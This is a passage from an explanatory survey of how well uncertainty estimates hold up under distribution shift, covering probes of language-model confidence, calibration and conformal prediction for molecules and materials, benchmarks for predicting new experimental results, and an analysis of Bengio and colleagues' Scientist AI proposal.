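where M is the number of options and H the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 1 when the model always picks the same option and 0 when all options are equally likely. Some examples with four options show how it differs from accuracy:

| Probability of the correct option | Other options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
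| 0.01 | 0.97 for one, 0.01 for the rest | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0 |

On arithmetic, where the held-out questions closely resembled the training questions, the probe's predictions tracked accuracy more closely than consistency. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, they had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from held-out specialties, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The medical probe gave high predictions to many questions on which the model consistently chose a wrong answer.

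Testing each model on the other datasets confirmed the pattern. Probes trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Yax and colleagues also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. The farther a question was from those training questions, the closer the probe's prediction was to consistency rather than accuracy.

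Their explanation is that the probe learns to estimate both consistency and accuracy. Consistency is a property of the model's own probabilities, so the probe can estimate it on any question, and it learned to do this early in training. To estimate accuracy on a particular kind of question, the probe needs examples of that kind. Learning that the model is good at adding small numbers and bad at multiplying large ones doesn't help the probe estimate what the model knows about eye diseases.

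Consistency is still a useful guide, because a competent model that strongly favors one option is usually right, but how often it is right depends on the subject. Suppose a model's highly consistent answers are right 90% of the time in the subjects used to train a probe and 60% of the time in a new one. If the probe learned to predict 0.9 for such answers, its predictions for them in the new subject will be 30 points too high.

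The probe also cannot identify which 40% are wrong. If many web pages repeat the same false statement, pretraining can give it as high a probability as a true one. The model then picks the wrong option every time, just as it would a right one. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. An ensemble has the same limitation when all its members share a mistake.

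The experiment doesn't prove this. A probe on a larger model, or one trained on many more subjects, might detect an internal difference between well-supported and merely repeated statements. Written reasoning might also reveal a contradiction that doesn't appear in a direct answer. The study tested neither possibility. It also reports correlations, which don't show how well calibrated the predictions were.

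### When confidence no longer separates right from wrong

In a new domain, probes that track consistency still carry some information about accuracy, but a model's stated confidence can carry almost none. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on an unusual task, attributing answers to authors by age, and compared their stated confidence with whether they were right.

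For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.119 over 324 answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o it was negative, meaning they were more confident on average when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 stated a confidence close to 88% for almost every answer. Mean confidence differed so much between models that it was easier to tell from a stated confidence which model had given it than whether the answer was right.

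This is a failure of discrimination, and recalibration can't repair it. Temperature scaling and similar methods preserve the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays where it was. More flexible methods that can change the order don't help either if right and wrong answers have the same distribution of confidence. In general, the chance that an answer with confidence c is right is

P(right | c) = a · f(c | right) / [a · f(c | right) + (1 − a) · f(c | wrong)]

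where a is the model's overall accuracy and f is how common the confidence c is among right or wrong answers. If the two distributions are the same, f cancels and the result is a, whatever c is. The best possible recalibration then gives every answer the same probability. On a task with 60% accuracy, it would state 60% each time, like the constant rain forecast in the first section.

Confidence that correlates weakly with correctness is only slightly more informative than the overall accuracy. If the correlation is r, the best straight-line adjustment of confidence reduces the squared error by a fraction r² compared with stating the overall accuracy every time. For Claude Fable 5 on the age task, the reduction is 1.4%.

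A rule that reversed the order of the confidences could use the information in a negative correlation. But detecting the correlation requires labeled answers from the new task, and a rule fitted to GPT-4o's answers would make Claude Fable 5's confidence worse.

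## Uncertainty estimates for new molecules and materials

Scientists searching for new drugs or materials create distribution shift on purpose. They train a model on measured compounds, then use it to predict the properties of compounds nobody has made. The most valuable candidates are often the least similar to the training data.

Ensembles are still among the most accurate methods for these tasks, but disagreement among their members often understates their errors on new kinds of compounds. Conformal prediction can guarantee the coverage of its intervals, but only if users know how the new compounds differ from the old ones or can measure some of the new ones.

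### Calibration for numerical predictions

Most of these models predict a number, such as a solubility or an energy, together with a standard deviation σ. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value should lie within 1.645σ of the prediction 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. A model is calibrated if its 90% intervals have 90% coverage, its 50% intervals 50%, and so on. If a model's errors are typically twice as large as σ implies, its 90% intervals cover only about 59% of the true values.

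The miscalibration area combines the gaps at every level:

MA = ∫₀¹ |C(α) − α| dα

where C(α) is the coverage of intervals stated at level α. The area is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. It is about 0.20 in the example where errors are twice as large as stated.

Like ECE, the miscalibration area doesn't measure discrimination, so researchers also compute the rank correlation between σ and the actual error. Even perfect uncertainty estimates don't reach a correlation of 1, because a very uncertain prediction can be close to the true value by chance.

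### How researchers imitate discovery

Chemists usually make molecules in series that share a core and differ in small attachments. A random split of the data puts members of the same series in both the training and test sets. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) warns that this flatters any model, because nearly identical molecules land on both sides. Stricter splits keep related compounds together:

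- Scaffold: all molecules with the same ring systems and connecting chains go to the same side.
- Element or structure: the test materials contain an element or a type of crystal structure that is missing from the training data.
- Property value: the model trains on low values, for example, and faces high ones in the test.
- Experimental round: the model trains on early rounds of a project and predicts later ones.

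*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, 2025) built 1,375 structure-based tests from six materials datasets, and none of the 12 networks was best on all of them. *TadA-Bench* (2026), which covers a million variants of one protein, found that models rank variants from later rounds worse than random splits had suggested.

A scaffold split only roughly imitates the discovery of new molecules, since two scaffolds can differ by a single atom. It also isn't always harder than a random split. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested a model that predicts whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. Its ECE was 0.075 on a random split and 0.046 on a scaffold split, though the mix of classes also differed between the two.

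### The 2020 benchmark on molecules

*Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) compared four families of methods on five datasets. The main network turned each molecule's atoms and bonds into 300 learned features.

| Family | Source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|
| Ensembles | Spread of 16 predictions, from separate networks, snapshots of one training run or dropout |
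| Mean-variance estimation | A second output of the network, trained to match the size of its errors |
| Distance | Average distance to the eight nearest training molecules |
| Hybrids | A Gaussian process or random forest (a set of decision trees) fitted to the network's features |

One study tested uncertainty methods on eight random splits and one scaffold split of each dataset. No method ranked errors well in every test. For mean-variance estimation, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error was about 0.65 on lipophilicity values (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water) calculated with a simple formula. On laboratory measurements, the correlation was about 0.1, and the quarter of predictions with the lowest stated uncertainty had larger errors than the test set as a whole. Measurement noise probably explains part of the lower correlation and larger errors,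 because no model can predict the noise for individual molecules.

The scaffold split had a larger effect on calibration. On the formula-based data, six of the network methods had miscalibration areas several times higher than on any random split. Ensembles of separately trained networks consistently underestimated their errors. The hybrids did well on the scaffold split, often better than on random splits. Hirschfeld and colleagues recommended the random forest version as a first choice.

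One likely reason is that the hybrids learned their uncertainty from the network's errors on validation molecules, which it had not trained on. The ensemble's uncertainty was only the spread of its members' predictions, which leaves out measurement noise and any error the members share.

### Interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Neural versions approximate quantum-mechanical calculations with far less computation, so researchers can use them to simulate how a material behaves. A simulation can reach arrangements unlike the training data, where a bad prediction may make the simulated atoms collide or fly apart.

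Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, compared ensembles with methods that use less compute because they need only one network. Mean-variance estimation ranked errors well on familiar arrangements of small molecules. It was the worst method when they trained potentials on 78 low-energy arrangements of ammonia, with energies of up to 5 kcal/mol, and tested them on arrangements with energies of up to 100 kcal/mol. The best methods in that test were the ensemble and a Gaussian mixture model, which measures how unusual a structure's internal features are compared with the training set.

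The ensemble also gave the most stable simulations, with 50% running to the end without atoms colliding or separating, compared with 33% for the Gaussian mixture and 25% for mean-variance estimation. Each method was then used to choose 40 more training structures. The share of stable runs rose by 52 points for the Gaussian mixture, which measures unfamiliarity, and by 30 to 40 points for the others, so measuring unfamiliarity was especially useful for choosing which structures to calculate next.

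### Why ensemble members agree on a wrong extrapolation

Ensemble members can share an error, as in the earlier example of deer photographed in forests, and their spread doesn't include it. If the shared error is 1 and the members' own errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is 0.3, but its average prediction is off by about 1.

In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, on simulated diamond, graphite and graphene. On structures similar to the training data, the average spread of the ensembles' predictions was about as large as their average error. They then stretched and compressed perfect crystals.

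Stretching diamond raised its true energy, but the predicted energy leveled off. Most of the true values for diamond fell outside the ensembles' one-standard-deviation bands. The training set contained 759 diamond structures, but their atomic environments barely overlapped with those in the test crystals. For all three materials, the ensembles' spread at first grew more slowly than the error, and under extreme distortion it stopped growing or shrank.

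The networks used an activation function whose output stays between −1 and 1. Far from the training data, most units may be stuck at one of these limits, so the predictions stop responding to the input and the spread stops growing. Kurniawan and colleagues found stuck units in strongly compressed graphene, but also in graphene near its normal spacing, so stuck units can't fully explain why the spread stops growing. The spread also leveled off in some tests of a more modern graph network.

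A high dropout rate widened the uncertainty bands, but at 80% the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve. A large spread is therefore a useful warning, but a structure can be unlike the training data and still have a small spread.

### Pretrained potentials in 2026

Many researchers now start from a large pretrained potential. *BLIPs* (2025) describes deep ensembles as still among the most effective methods for potentials, but notes that training several models of this size is usually infeasible. A shallow ensemble uses several copies of only the last part of the network, each initialized separately. *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles* (Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin, 2025) found that these ensembles often give higher uncertainty to unfamiliar classes of molecules and materials.

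Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, tested whether the size of that uncertainty is right. They trained uncertainty estimators on about 12 million inorganic crystal structures, keeping the potential itself fixed. They then applied them to seven datasets of adsorption energies, the energy change when a molecule sticks to a surface. Before the shift, they recalibrated each estimator on crystals. These are the results for the newer of their two potentials, averaged over the seven adsorption datasets:

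| | Distance | Mean-variance | Shallow ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration area, crystals, recalibrated | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Miscalibration area, adsorption, not recalibrated | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Miscalibration area, adsorption, recalibrated | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Rank correlation, crystals | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation, adsorption | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

After recalibration, the shallow ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on crystals but very poorly calibrated on adsorption energies, where recalibration had made it worse. Its original intervals were too wide on crystals, so recalibration cut them roughly in half. On most of the adsorption datasets, judging by the average errors, the intervals appear to have been too narrow already. The distance method's intervals were far too wide on all the datasets, so a similar cut helped.

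Distance to the training data gave the best calibration after the shift, although it ranked errors worst on crystals. All three methods ranked errors about equally poorly on the new data. This was a demanding test because an adsorption energy is a difference between several predicted energies, and the estimators had trained only on the energies of single structures.

Using some data from the new task greatly improved calibration. On the two datasets with larger organic molecules, Schmid and colleagues trained the estimators further and recalibrated them on other molecules from the same dataset. The miscalibration area then fell below 0.1 in almost every case.

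### Proteins

Protein engineers have a similar problem when they train a model on proteins with a few mutations and want to predict the effect of many. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) compared seven methods on eight splits of three protein datasets. Ensembles were often among the most accurate neural methods but also among the worst calibrated. Gaussian processes and a simple Bayesian linear model were often better calibrated. On the hardest splits, most methods' uncertainty estimates had almost no correlation with their errors.

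Greenman and colleagues also simulated a search for the best proteins. Methods that used uncertainty to choose the next experiments usually beat random choice, but never beat simply testing the proteins with the highest predicted values.

Overall, ensembles lead the benchmarks in accuracy but not in calibration. Gaussian processes on learned features have done better on new scaffolds and some proteins, and distance measures have done better on some unfamiliar structures. Neither is reliable enough to use without checking it on the new data.

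### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. In its simplest form, it takes four steps:

1. Set aside n measured compounds that the model has not trained on.
2. Compute the size of the model's error on each.
3. Sort the errors and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1.
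4. Add and subtract that error from each new prediction.

With 99 calibration compounds, the 90th smallest error sets the width of the prediction interval. If a new compound comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model will have wide intervals.

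Srivastava and Kassetty tested what happens when the calibration compounds come from the wrong distribution. They trained a lipophilicity model on a dataset of 4,200 molecules and tested it on molecules whose scaffolds occur only once in the data. The model used decision trees, not a neural network, but the conformal argument is the same for both.

| Test molecules | Calibration molecules | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width | Root mean square error |
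|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Random split | 90.5% | 2.81 | 0.66 |
| New scaffolds | Familiar scaffolds | 84.1% | 2.67 | 0.78 |
| New scaffolds | New scaffolds | 90.4% | 3.08 | 0.78 |

Calibrating on new scaffolds restored coverage by widening every interval by the same amount, so the same molecules still had the widest intervals. Interval width had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with how novel a molecule was, and 0.31 with how much the measured values of its nearest training neighbors varied.

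Discarding the molecules with the widest intervals did not improve the search for promising compounds. Of the 124 molecules with the highest predictions, 61.5% were in the desired range. When Srivastava and Kassetty removed the 20% of molecules with the widest intervals before making this selection, the share fell to 59.1%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all compounds. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, conformal sets for the blood-brain task contained the correct class for 64.8% of compounds in the rarer class on random splits and 61.3% on scaffold splits. Calibrating each class separately raised the scaffold-split figure to 94.1%. Without separate calibration, results ranged from 38% to 80% across the ten scaffold splits, so a result from one split, such as Srivastava and Kassetty's, may not hold for another.

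### Weighting for a known shift

If the shift is pure covariate shift and its form is known, weighting the calibration errors can restore the coverage guarantee. As in the earlier method for choosing a temperature, each error's weight is the frequency of its kind of compound among the new molecules divided by its frequency in the calibration set. The weighted ranking of errors then sets the width of the interval. Suppose 90% of the calibration molecules belong to a common series, where errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10% belong to a rare series, where the standard deviation is 1. The ordinary 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.90. If half of the new molecules belong to the rare series, coverage falls to 78%. Weights of 0.56 for the common series and 5 for the rare one widen the interval to plus or minus 1.31, which restores coverage to 90%.

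If the new compound's own weight exceeds a ninth of the calibration set's total weight, the 90% interval includes every possible value. The guarantee still holds, but the interval is useless. This is the correct result when almost nothing in the calibration set resembles the new compound.

### Molecules chosen by the model

Ordinary weighting isn't enough when compounds are chosen using the model's own predictions, because searching for the best prediction also selects for large errors. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true value of 0 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The model's 90% intervals will contain the true value for about 900 of them. But the highest prediction will typically be about 3.2, and its interval will almost certainly miss the true value.

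Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift, because the new inputs depend on the training data through the model. Their method considers every possible value y for the designed molecule:

1. Add the molecule to the training data as if its measured value were y.
2. Leave out each training example in turn, refit the model and compute the error on the example left out.
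3. Weight that error by how likely the design algorithm, using the refitted model, would have been to choose that example, divided by how common the example is in the training distribution.
4. Keep y in the interval if the designed molecule's own error is not unusually large in the weighted ranking.

This method guarantees coverage for any model and any number of training examples, as long as the relation between molecule and property stays fixed. It needs the probabilities used to compute the weights, which researchers can calculate if they know both their design algorithm and how they generated the original molecules. It can also take a lot of computation, with about 20,000 model fits for 100 training examples and 200 possible property values.

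*Is novelty predictable?* (2023) points out that a Bayesian interval for a designed protein, by contrast, does not depend on how the protein was chosen. The interval therefore needs no weights, but it does depend on the prior.

### When the weights are unknown

Chemists rarely know how common each kind of molecule is in the old and new data, so they have to estimate the weights from unlabeled examples. The weights also work only within the range of the calibration data, as *KMM-CP* (2026) notes, so they can't help with types of chemistry missing from that data.

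*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) shows that weighted conformal prediction can fail badly when the weights have no upper limit or researchers have to estimate them. Where new compounds are common and calibration compounds are scarce, standard estimators make the weights too large. The paper proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly higher coverage than needed.

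*ConfHit* (2026) reports that estimated weights largely corrected a shift between molecular scaffolds. But the experiment used 30 scaffolds that also appeared in the test set, so the overlap this correction requires was already present.

Even correct weights guarantee coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies how far coverage can fall short with one particular set. The possible shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of calibration examples and depends on how strong the shift is.

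Without overlap, a laboratory has to measure some of the new compounds. Measuring nine chosen at random is enough for a valid 90% interval, which extends as far as the largest of the nine errors. But about 13% of random sets of nine would give intervals that cover less than 80% of the remaining compounds.

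## Predicting experiments whose results are unknown, and the Scientist AI proposal

Researchers can ask a language model to predict the result of almost any experiment, from the yield of a reaction to the effect of a drug on a gene. If the model's probabilities were reliable, a laboratory could skip experiments whose outcome is nearly certain and spend its budget on the others. This kind of prediction is harder than predicting one property of new compounds because the questions come from many fields.

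One 2026 study found that language models predict new results about as accurately as experts but cannot reliably identify which of their predictions are correct. In another, training greatly improved a model's probabilities, but the gain in discrimination did not carry over to a new field. The Scientist AI proposal aims to improve probabilities by averaging over explicit theories, but it also relies on a trained network that can fail on unfamiliar questions.

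### Turning new papers into questions

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers that first appeared after March 31, 2025. Specialists described each experiment's setup and measurements and wrote a question about the result, which they withheld. They also listed helpful background knowledge, mainly from studies the paper cited. Two rounds of expert reviewers checked the questions. The work took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000.

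About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% require a written prediction and 28% require a number. A number counts as correct if it falls in a range that experts set to allow for measurement error. A language model graded the written predictions against experts' criteria, and grading with a second model did not significantly change the measured accuracy.

The team tested 15 models with web search switched off. A separate group of experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, and the experts' was about 20%. The experts scored 9% in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

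Adding the experts' background knowledge raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average. Part of this gain came from facts the models had already learned, since removing those facts usually lowered accuracy. When the models wrote their own background knowledge first, most became less accurate. Although the experts' knowledge improved accuracy, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same.

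The models did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on questions with numerical answers. Rewriting multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones lowered accuracy, even though the experiments were the same. This effect of question format matters when comparing these results with BrainBench, a 2024 benchmark in which models and neuroscientists had to pick out a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models beat the neuroscientists, but choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than predicting a result.

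### Which predictions to trust

For each prediction in SciPredict, models and experts also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the answer, how difficult the question was, and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment.

The experts were right about 5% of the time when they rated a prediction infeasible and about 80% of the time when they rated it fully feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence or feasibility they stated. A rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so the ratings test discrimination, although Sehwag and colleagues call the models' result a failure of calibration.

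The models were also more accurate on questions that the experts considered feasible. Some outcomes are therefore easier for both people and models to predict, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this difference.

Even the experts could seldom make a prediction reliable enough to act on. If their accuracy was 20% overall, 80% on questions they gave the top feasibility rating, and at least 5% at every other rating, then they gave the top rating to at most a fifth of the questions.

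The newest models in the test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger ones have since appeared. Across the 15 models, accuracy at predicting results correlated at 0.46 with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, so newer models will probably predict more results correctly. This correlation doesn't show whether their confidence has become more informative.

### Probabilities for biological hypotheses

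Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked for actual probabilities. Each of their questions states a hypothesis, gives up to 16 results from related experiments and withholds the result that settles it. The hypotheses come from three kinds of data:

- Drug response: whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
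- Gene dependency: whether a line of cancer cells needs a gene in order to grow.
- Genetic association: whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

Half of the hypotheses in each group are true. The study's Brier score uses only the probability that the hypothesis is true, so it is half the two-class score used earlier. A forecaster that always states 50% scores 0.25.

The team trained an open model, Qwen3, on 32,000 questions from each group and named the trained versions Ibis0. Two versions state a probability in text, and one of them reasons in writing first. Both receive a reward of 1 minus the squared error, which is a proper scoring rule. A third version outputs a single number instead of text and is trained on negative log-likelihood.

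| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, direct answer | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, numerical output | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

The calibration error is similar to ECE but uses smoothing instead of bins. All three untrained models ranked hypotheses better than chance, but their Brier scores were worse than the score from always predicting 50%. The probabilities they gave were mostly too low.

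Label shift may explain much of this. Only about 9% of the original drug measurements show a significant effect, and about 10% of gene and cell-line pairs are dependencies, but the benchmark raises the share of true hypotheses to 50%. If a calibrated prediction is 25% under a 10% base rate, the same evidence should give 75% under the benchmark's base rate. The results by group fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 had a calibration error of 0.33 on drug response and 0.31 on gene dependency, but only 0.08 on genetic associations, which come from a catalog of mostly positive results.

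The base rate is probably only part of the problem. Instructing the models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made discrimination worse. Recalibrating their probabilities with labeled answers brought calibration close to Ibis0's but left discrimination unchanged.

The models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues revealed the evidence one piece at a time and compared each change in the log-odds of a model's probability with the change that the outcomes justified. When the untrained Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its updates were about eight times too large. For the direct-answer version of Ibis0, the justified change was 89% of the change the model made, with a margin of error that included 100%, which would mean no overreaction. Random variation in the models' answers makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is.

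### A new field

To test the trained model on an unfamiliar kind of experiment, Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version on two groups and tested it on the third. These are the Brier scores on the third group:

| Test group | Untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two groups | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug response | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Gene dependency | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
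| Genetic association | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on other groups helped, but on two of the three groups the model still did no better than always stating 50%. The team split the improvement into calibration and separation, which is how well the probabilities distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. Between 58% and 86% of the calibration gain carried over, but essentially none of the separation gain did. The trained probes that tracked consistency on unfamiliar questions had a similar weakness.

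The calibration gain may overstate how well calibration transfers to a new field. All three groups have the same 50% base rate, so a model can learn it from two groups and apply it to the third. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A new field would have its own base rate, which the model would not know.

### Leakage, near-duplicates and missing failures

A date limit protects a benchmark only from models whose training data ends before that date. Sehwag and colleagues applied the limit to a paper's first online version, which excluded results already public as preprints. A conference talk or an earlier paper from the same group could still reveal a result, but the models' low accuracy suggests that few of them were trained on the answers. The limit will stop protecting the benchmark as newer models train on text from after March 2025.

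The biological hypotheses are less protected against models having already seen the answers. Each question omits its result, but the results come from public databases, so a commercial model may have been trained on some of them. The result that answers a test question also appeared as evidence in the benchmark's own training or validation data for 0.6% of drug questions, 10% of dependency questions and 53% of genetic ones. Removing these questions changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the overlap doesn't explain their advantage.

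A result can also be new but nearly implied by known ones. On the genetic questions, the numerical version of Ibis0 gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before seeing any evidence. People often inherit neighboring variants together, so a known association for one variant can nearly determine the answer for another. Random splits of molecules have the same problem. A good score on such questions is weak evidence of how well a model would predict an experiment with no close precedent.

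Publication bias is harder to correct. Suppose 30 of 100 experiments succeed, and researchers publish 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. The literature then contains 27 successes and 14 failures, so 66% of its results are successes. A model calibrated on the literature would assign a typical new experiment a 66% chance of success, more than twice the true rate. Testing the model on a benchmark drawn from published papers would not reveal the error, because the benchmark's answers have the same bias.

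Publication depends on both whether an experiment succeeded and how surprising its result is. If only success mattered, this would be label shift, and the usual correction would apply once someone knew the true success rate. But when journals favor surprising results, sensible forecasts are wrong unusually often on questions based on published experiments. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam had a similar effect. Selection for success and selection for surprise can push a model's measured calibration in opposite directions.

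### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a different way to obtain such probabilities. Their system, called Scientist AI, would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They proposed it mainly for safety, because they expect powerful systems with goals to be dangerous.

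One part, the world model, generates theories that explain the observed data as causes and effects. Each theory T gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data D and how briefly it can be stated:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) · P(D | T)

The answer to a question is the average over all theories:

P(answer | question, D) = Σ_T P(answer | question, T) · P(T | D)

Suppose two theories of a drug fit the data equally well, and one is two bits shorter. The shorter theory gets a weight of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. If the shorter theory gives a 1% chance of a dangerous side effect and the longer one gives 90%, the weighted average is about 19%. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to keep both theories, so the network might learn only the shorter one and report 1%.

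This is a Bayesian model average over theories instead of network weights. Theories may have an advantage under shift because a correct causal law also applies where nobody has collected data. For example, the laws of physics can be stated briefly but cover many situations that no one has measured.

Nobody can list every theory or compute all their consequences, so the second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that learns to approximate the average. Much of its training would use examples simulated from the world model's theories. With enough computing power, its answers should converge to the true average.

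The main development of 2026 is a formal argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In this version of the Scientist AI proposal, the training data separate facts from claims. A published finding enters as "these researchers reported X", and the model must estimate whether X is true. An added component, the Explainer, generates sets of intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a possible mechanism. The network estimates the statements' probability, and the system averages over several sets.

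Under the assumptions of the paper's central theorem, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that conceals harm in a coordinated way. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, which are the most relevant to distribution shift. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

### Where shift enters

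The inference machine is a neural network trained to approximate the exact average, so it can be wrong on questions unlike those it was trained on. Bengio and colleagues describe its fast answers as potentially "incoherent and brittle out of distribution". They also prove that, with enough training, it will rarely be overconfident compared with the exact average. At one setting, overconfidence means giving a probability above 95% when the exact average is below 90%.

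The proof assumes that the network converges to the exact average on the questions users will ask. A failure requires the network to differ from that average by more than 5 points, so if large gaps become rare on those questions, failures do too. The proof therefore assumes most of what a user worried about distribution shift would want proved.

Limited computing power can also distort the system's choice of theories. Quantum physics covers all of chemistry in principle, but its consequences for large molecules are too hard to compute. The system would therefore come to favor approximations that need less computation and work on the data it has. These may hold only within a limited range, and a new experiment can fall outside it.

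Theories can predict the same results for every experiment so far and different results for the next one. Their relative weight then depends entirely on the prior, as it did when exact Bayesian networks failed on black pixels. This situation will be common for the most interesting questions, because scientists often choose an experiment on which the leading theories predict different results.

A preference for short theories may handle the black pixels themselves well, since a theory in which they don't matter is probably shorter. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in. If a different language made the first drug theory two bits longer than the second, the weights would reverse and the chance of a side effect would rise from 19% to 72%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves the choice of language open.

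The search can also miss a good theory altogether. If it never found the second drug theory, the system would report 1%, and training the inference machine further would only make it reproduce that figure more exactly.

The 2026 argument assumes that every future event follows a causal mechanism that also operated in the past. This is reasonable for laws of nature, but the data must also reveal the mechanism. If no experiment has triggered it, the correct theory may have little weight. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognize the relevant hazards.

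The framework could in principle account for publication bias, because it models which observations enter the dataset as well as what they show. If the system found a good theory of publishing, it could infer that many failures are missing and lower its predicted probabilities of success. That theory may be hard to find, because the published record contains little direct evidence about unpublished results.

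### Replies and what has been tested

To reduce errors on unfamiliar questions, the proponents first suggest using the Explainer to do more computation on each question. Tests of ordinary language models give mixed support for this. Models that reason at length were better calibrated on life expectancy, but GPT-5.2 with its most extensive reasoning was badly overconfident about future events. In the biological study, Ibis0 did slightly worse with reasoning than without it. These models didn't average over competing explanations as the Explainer would, so the results are only indirect evidence.

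A second reply is that the system can generate its own training questions, including rare situations absent from real data. The proposal compares this to AlphaGo, which became superhuman at the board game Go by playing simulated games. But a system doing science has to discover the rules, which are already known in Go, and its simulated questions can cover only what its current theories allow. The proposal notes that this approach has generally worked less well when a system had to learn its world model.

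Igoe and colleagues got a small, encouraging result when they trained a simulator to produce plausible outcomes for experiments and used it to choose which experiment to reveal next. The first choice reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.131 bits when they used real outcomes from the training data and at most 0.062 bits when a language model picked the experiment directly. But they measured uncertainty with the same model that guided the choices, which favors their method. The experiments also came from the three groups they had trained the simulator on, so the result doesn't show that simulation helps in a new field.

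To reduce the risk of missing theories, the proponents would give the system every theory human scientists have proposed. This prevents it from overlooking a known explanation but doesn't help with one nobody has thought of.

Their last reply is to use the probabilities cautiously. The system would put confidence intervals around its estimates, apply stricter limits when the intervals are wide, and withhold an answer when the risk is too high. If the limit on the probability of harm is 1% and the estimate is 0.5% with an interval reaching 3%, the system would reject the action. This works only if the intervals widen on unfamiliar questions, and those from ensembles and conformal methods often don't. The approach also suits a safety check better than a scientific forecast, because a laboratory that gets no answer still has to run the experiment.

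The 2025 proposal acknowledges that researchers had tried its inference methods only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than leading AI models. The 2026 argument gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished algorithm, and it leaves measuring the error from limited computation to future work. Bengio and colleagues suggest tests of their assumptions, such as checking whether the system gives the same probability to a statement and its translation. A test under distribution shift would also have to withhold a whole field from training, as the biological study did, and check whether averaging over theories preserves the discrimination that Ibis0 lost.
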